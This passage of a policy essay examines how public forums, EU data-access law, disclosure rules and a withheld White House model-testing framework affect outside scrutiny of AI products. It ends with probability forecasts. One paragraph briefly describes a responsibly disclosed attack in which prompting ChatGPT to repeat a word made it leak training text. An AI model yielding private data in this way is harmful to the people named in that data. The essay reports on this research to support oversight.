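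Fake comments are older than language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. Many of those were form letters, which staff can group and read once. A model can word each comment differently, so staff have to read them all or trust software to sort them. Reading 20,000 comments at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

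The number of comments matters less to federal agencies than headlines suggest. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both read and answered public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot* that federal rulemaking law doesn't require agencies to consider volume, and that agencies focus on the substance of the arguments. Elected boards are more easily impressed by large numbers of comments. The bigger danger for federal agencies is thousands of distinct, plausible arguments that staff have to check, much like curl's good bug reports.

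A 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would give every agency a year to set a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. The Los Angeles regulator is considering a secure comment portal. If such a portal requires proof of identity, it will keep out some fakes and also some people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who wants to comment on a rule her employer opposes.

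### Access by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the most ambitious attempt to replace voluntary data access with a legal right. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

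On August 31, 2026, the European Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to the list of services designated under the Digital Services Act, giving them until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Reddit had declared 57.2 million EU users and ChatGPT 159.1 million (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for chatbots.

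Article 40 of the Act gives researchers one way to get data that is already public and another to get internal data, such as how a platform flags problem posts. Only researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can get the internal data. The European Commission's guidance (2025) says these researchers must belong to a research institution, study risks that the Act covers and make their results free to the public.

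By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reports that they had approved none four months later. Researchers must apply separately for each platform, and regulators send questions back over several rounds. The Commission has enforced the part of the Act about public data, and its first fine under the Act, against X, was partly for obstructing researchers.

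ChatGPT's users exposed the GPT-4o problem within days, without having to apply for access to data. Vetted researchers may eventually learn things that no user could, such as how often a chatbot encourages people to stop taking medication, but the application process is far too slow to catch a bad update. The Act's rules for platforms also don't cover private group chats, so researchers can't use them to see discussions that move there.

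The big platforms have to publish their risk assessments and audits every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a tool that lets an AI assistant search the documents and cite the page. So AI can also make oversight easier, at least where a law makes the documents public.

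Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do so for older models. Under the official template, they must list the largest tenth of the web domains they scraped, but need only describe most licensed material and users' data in general terms. A reader could find out from the summary whether a big repair forum was in the training data, but couldn't use it to repeat the audit of the C4 dataset.

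California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymized yearly summary. Officials may therefore learn more about incidents than they would from Reddit, while the public learns less and has to wait longer for it.

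### When a closed circle helps

Some checks on AI companies work better in private. An employee who posts a warning on an open forum may lose her job for it. In May 2024, former OpenAI employees gave the news site Vox exit documents that threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story appeared. The sources needed a private way to reach a journalist who could then publish the story openly.

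People who find a security flaw often tell the company first and the public later, so that attackers can't use the flaw before the company fixes it. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages of its training text, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published 90 days later.

That private disclosure still depended on open text. To show that ChatGPT had memorized the passages rather than invented them, the team compared them with about nine terabytes of text from public training datasets. The team could not have confirmed the memorization this way if the original text had come from private groups.

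Trusted testers can try a model before its release, when the company can still change it easily. They can also look for dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons, that nobody should demonstrate on a public forum. But their warnings only help if somebody acts on them. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, and the public learned of those doubts only because the company chose to mention them afterwards.

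### The framework nobody outside can read

The US government now has its own closed process for testing AI models. In August 2026 the White House finalized a "voluntary" framework for reviewing advanced models before release. CBS News confirmed in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had not published the text. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1.

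The nonprofit argues in Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that officials are choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress or the public. This is one side's case in a lawsuit, but if the rules are fair, officials could easily answer it by publishing them.

The government did release 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was surprised by the speed of the response but called the result "very partly" revealing. On October 30, officials declined to release the key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

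Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's list, posted by Protect Democracy, of the records it withheld. The 30 records total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself, and another is a draft executive order that the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 are mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government's reasons for withholding the records include national security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege.

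Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If officials published their test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and spies might use a list of early users to choose targets. Those reasons don't obviously justify withholding all seven pages of the framework, which might cover only who tests a model, for how long and what happens if it fails. Outsiders don't know who most of the testers are, so they can't judge whether the testers are competent or independent of the companies.

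### Who is doing the closing?

The White House has kept its framework secret, Twitter ended free access to its data, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, and developers hide their training mixtures. None of these decisions was a response to machine-written posts, so removing all AI-written text would not reverse them.

Reddit's data restrictions and the news sites' blocks on the Internet Archive are responses to scraping for AI rather than to AI-written text. Only two of the five channels would clearly improve without AI-written text. Agencies would have fewer comments to sort, and people would have less reason to doubt a stranger's story about a chatbot.

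So far the damage to both seems limited. The clearest case of AI-written comments is still a student's experiment from 2019, though nobody would notice well-written fakes. The damage could grow quickly if agencies and forums respond by shutting out everyone they can't identify.

The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the public can still read forums. If the largest ones stay open to readers until 2030, even with stricter rules about who may post, there is perhaps a 15 percent chance that closing will noticeably delay the discovery of serious failures in widely used AI products. The chance is about 50 percent if they close to readers and most hobby discussion moves into private groups, and about 65 percent if vetted researchers in Europe are also still waiting for useful data in 2030. One way to check the forecast would be to record how many days pass between a product's release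 and the first public report of each serious failure.

Forums have little influence over what developers disclose about their training text. Whether forums close or not, the chance that outsiders will be able to audit the full training text of a leading company's best model in 2030 is below 5 percent.
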